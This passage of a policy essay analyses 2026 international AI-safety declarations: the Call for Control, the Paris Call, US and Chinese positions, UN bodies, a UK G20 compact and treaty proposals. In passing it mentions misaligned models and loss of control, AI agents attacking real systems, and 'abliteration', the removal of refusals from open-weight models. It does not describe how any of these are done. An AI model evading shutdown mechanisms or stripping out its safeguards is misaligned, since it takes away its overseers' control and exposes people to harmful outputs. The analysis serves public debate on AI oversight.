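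Mandatory testing goes further than anything in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, where governments only accepted a role in promoting evaluations. But the leaders addressed this demand to companies, and only a legislator can make testing mandatory in any lasting way. The signatories included von der Leyen, whose Commission already enforces testing duties under the AI Act, and several national leaders who could have promised a law at home, but none of them did so in the Call.

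The call for shared incident reports addresses the most obvious omission from the earlier texts, the lack of any duty to warn other governments. The leaders were partly addressing themselves, but under the Toronto rules for scoring summit promises, "call for" does not count as a commitment, so a signatory that never reported an incident would not have broken a promise.

The international institution is the newest idea and the least developed. It would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, so somebody would have to set the thresholds first, and governments had failed even to propose any after Seoul. By agreeing only to "explore" the idea, the leaders also left for later whether "verification" would mean inspecting data centres, checking companies' test results, or something milder.

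Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed when the Call appeared. A version that the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries, Stanciuc reported. It did not include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, mentioned France's absence in its headline. Seven weeks later, France hosted a declaration of its own.

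### What does the Paris Call add?

Macron gathered about 50 people, including heads of government, AI executives and researchers, at the Élysée Palace and by video on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The resulting declaration refers to the companies' commitments at Seoul, the Security Council's meeting in September and the Call for Control as groundwork. It does not mention the Bletchley Declaration or any text that governments agreed to at Seoul.

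The published lists of signatories differ, although each gives 9 November as the date of signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands published a list the next day that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, without giving a reason.

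The wording also changed slightly. In Canada's version, participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. The addition is small, but verification was among the things governments left out entirely at Bletchley and Seoul.

Governments, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on what already exists. They single out the risks of cyber misuse, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The safety institutes'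 network already compares methods, but a standard format would let a government without an institute compare British and Japanese test results.

**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers commit to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop the models under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the kind of prototype that OpenAI was testing in July, which the Seoul ministers' frameworks probably did not. However, the declaration doesn't specify when a company must use these mechanisms. Companies made a stronger commitment at Seoul, where they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds.

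The participants describe rapid alert systems as "essential" and commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not name a contact in each capital or set a time limit for warnings.

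Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is the clearest promise governments make in the text. It may also be the first to embarrass a government, because the UK is on the Dutch list and, nine days after the signing, a House of Commons committee named whistleblower protection among the gaps in British law.

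The declaration also touches on two subjects that governments avoided at Bletchley and Seoul. In it, governments recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but want to preserve the benefits of open models. Neither passage commits anyone to a rule, and a shutdown mechanism doesn't help once a company has released the weights, because the copies are outside its control.

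Both autumn texts still omit military use. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), issued three days after the Paris meeting, does include defence, but as a field in which the two countries want to work together more closely.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, has criticised the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the criticism the day after the signing and noted that the Call contains no shared limits on risk. Neither the French government nor the companies appear to have answered CeSIA publicly.

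The criticism is right about enforcement, since a signatory that ignores the declaration faces no penalty and no one is assigned to monitor compliance. Some of the firmer passages also depend on rules that may not exist. The participants commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This has some force in France, because the EU's AI Act applies there. The UK has no statutory standards for frontier models, so the commitment may require very little of a British developer.

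The Paris Call is weaker than the Call for Control on outside testing. In the Call for Control, in September, leaders wanted testing before deployment to be mandatory. In the Paris Call, in November, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", in a way that fits their "existing practices and arrangements". A company could satisfy that by continuing as before. One likely explanation is that the companies had to agree to the wording in November, whereas in September leaders were only making demands of them.

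But the text is more specific than most of what came before it. By early 2028, say, anyone could check whether the repository exists, whether governments publish evaluation results in a common format, and whether each has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Most of the thirty promises in the Bletchley and Seoul texts are too vague to check this way. CeSIA's point about shared limits is the more serious one, because developers could use a common method to measure risk and still not know how much risk is too much.

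A company also risks little by signing if nobody follows up. Mistral AI, for example, signed the Paris Call after missing the deadline for the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

### Where do the United States and China stand?

American officials took part in the Paris discussions, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting on 9 November, but the United States did not sign the text. President Trump opposes global controls on AI, and his administration prefers agreements with American companies, such as the White House Accord.

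Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of the largest American developers, signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, also signed, but Google and Meta did not. The declaration therefore covers some American frontier developers, but no government with authority over them has promised to enforce their commitments.

China, by contrast, agreed to the Paris summit statement in 2025 and the New Delhi declaration in 2026, which were open to a wide range of countries and committed signatories to little. It signed neither autumn text, and no Chinese company is on the Paris Call's lists. This fits China's stated preference for bodies that any country can join, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in July 2025. Chinese officials may also see little reason to sign a text drafted in Paris or Oslo if their main competitor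 stays out.

India is also missing from both, which gets less attention. It has fewer frontier developers than the other two, but it is a very large market for their models and hosted the most recent summit.

### Can the United Nations do more?

The UN brings together the United States, China and India, which the autumn declarations do not. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly discussion among all member states. Neither body can set rules or inspect laboratories, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

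The Security Council has more power because the UN Charter lets it impose duties on every state, as it did in Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. On 23 September 2026, two days after the Call for Control, the heads of leading AI companies addressed the Council and asked for regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

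A month later, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) introduced the French foreign minister's account of the session by describing the episode as unprecedented. The Council had discussed AI since 2023, but never so soon after AI agents had attacked real systems. The Paris Call cites the meeting but no resolution from it. Any binding decision would need the United States and China not to veto it, and a resolution that satisfied both would probably be about as strong as the Bletchley Declaration.

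The next day, Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. There was more agreement at the UN that week on the need to act than on what to do.

### The G20 and the next summit

The UK will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union that mainly discusses the world economy. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of the presidency. The UK wants to use it to agree on common global principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), which quoted the speech from news agencies.

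On 30 November Burnham gave the plan more detail. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he urged nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the four guardrails of a proposed "Manchester Compact":

- human intervention when AI goes wrong;
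- disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents;
- independent safety checks;
- safeguards against misuse.

No other government has agreed to the compact yet. The AI Security Institute is due to propose standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the government told Parliament on 27 November that it would set out its full priorities only after that summit (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

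The compact would add little substance to the Paris Call, which already has a counterpart to each of the four guardrails, but it could widen membership considerably because the United States, China and India all belong to the G20. Writing for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the G20 presidency gives the UK a chance to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs both Washington and Beijing on board. That need is also the plan's weakness, because the G20 works by consensus and any member can block a text or insist on milder wording. The Bletchley draft softened considerably when China and the United States both had to accept it.

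The plan also has a domestic drawback. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that developers would find it harder to avoid a shared standard by withholding a model from one country. But if the agreement fails or takes years, the UK will have neither the agreement nor the law. Burnham would be in a stronger negotiating position if he could offer other governments a British law as a template.

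The AI summits will continue alongside the G20, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Nobody has yet made clear how the summit, the Global Dialogue's session in New York that May and the British G20 presidency will divide the work, so the same officials may end up negotiating similar text three times in a year.

### What would a binding agreement look like?

More than 300 prominent figures have backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the September 2025 appeal for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the time that the campaign would be difficult. With a few weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement and are not publicly negotiating one.

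Researchers have worked out in some detail how one could function. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from the control of nuclear technology, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have weapons. The proposal has several layers:

1. Each country regulates large training runs on its own territory, for instance by requiring approval in advance and reports on how data centres are used. A run counts as large if it exceeds a set amount of computing power.
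2. A new international agency checks whether each country's rules are adequate and whether the country enforces them.
3. Countries that produce advanced AI chips agree to sell them only to countries that have passed this check.
4. The United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership between governments and companies.

The third layer adds a consequence for not complying, which every declaration since Bletchley has lacked. Under the Seoul texts, a country with no rules for frontier AI could still build a large data centre, but under this scheme it couldn't import the chips until it had passed a law and let the agency examine how the law worked. Even governments that care little about AI safety would have an economic reason to comply. The idea is also more practical than it sounds, because a handful of companies in a few countries design and make the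 most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to leading makers of those machines, are both on the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

The main obstacle is that the scheme has the least power over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Most frontier developers work in the United States, which controls so much of the chip supply that nobody could credibly threaten to cut it off. It would have to accept outside checks voluntarily, while its president rejects international control of AI. China already faces American limits on chip imports, so the promise of chips might tempt it, but the threat of losing them weakens each year as it builds its own industry. The nuclear precedent has a similar flaw, because the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections it requires of its other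 members.

One of the paper's premises has also weakened. It describes frontier regulation as "now government policy" in the United States, China, the EU and the UK, and uses 10²⁶ computing operations as the size of a frontier training run. The American order that used this number is no longer in force, and the UK has no frontier AI law, so an agency would find little to certify in either country.

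Other researchers want a stricter treaty, under which countries would not build superintelligence until they knew how to do so safely. They acknowledge that inspectors might leak sensitive information, that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and that the United States would give up its lead, but they think a race would be worse. A government that thinks the risk is much lower would have no reason to accept these drawbacks, and governments still have no agreed estimate of that risk.
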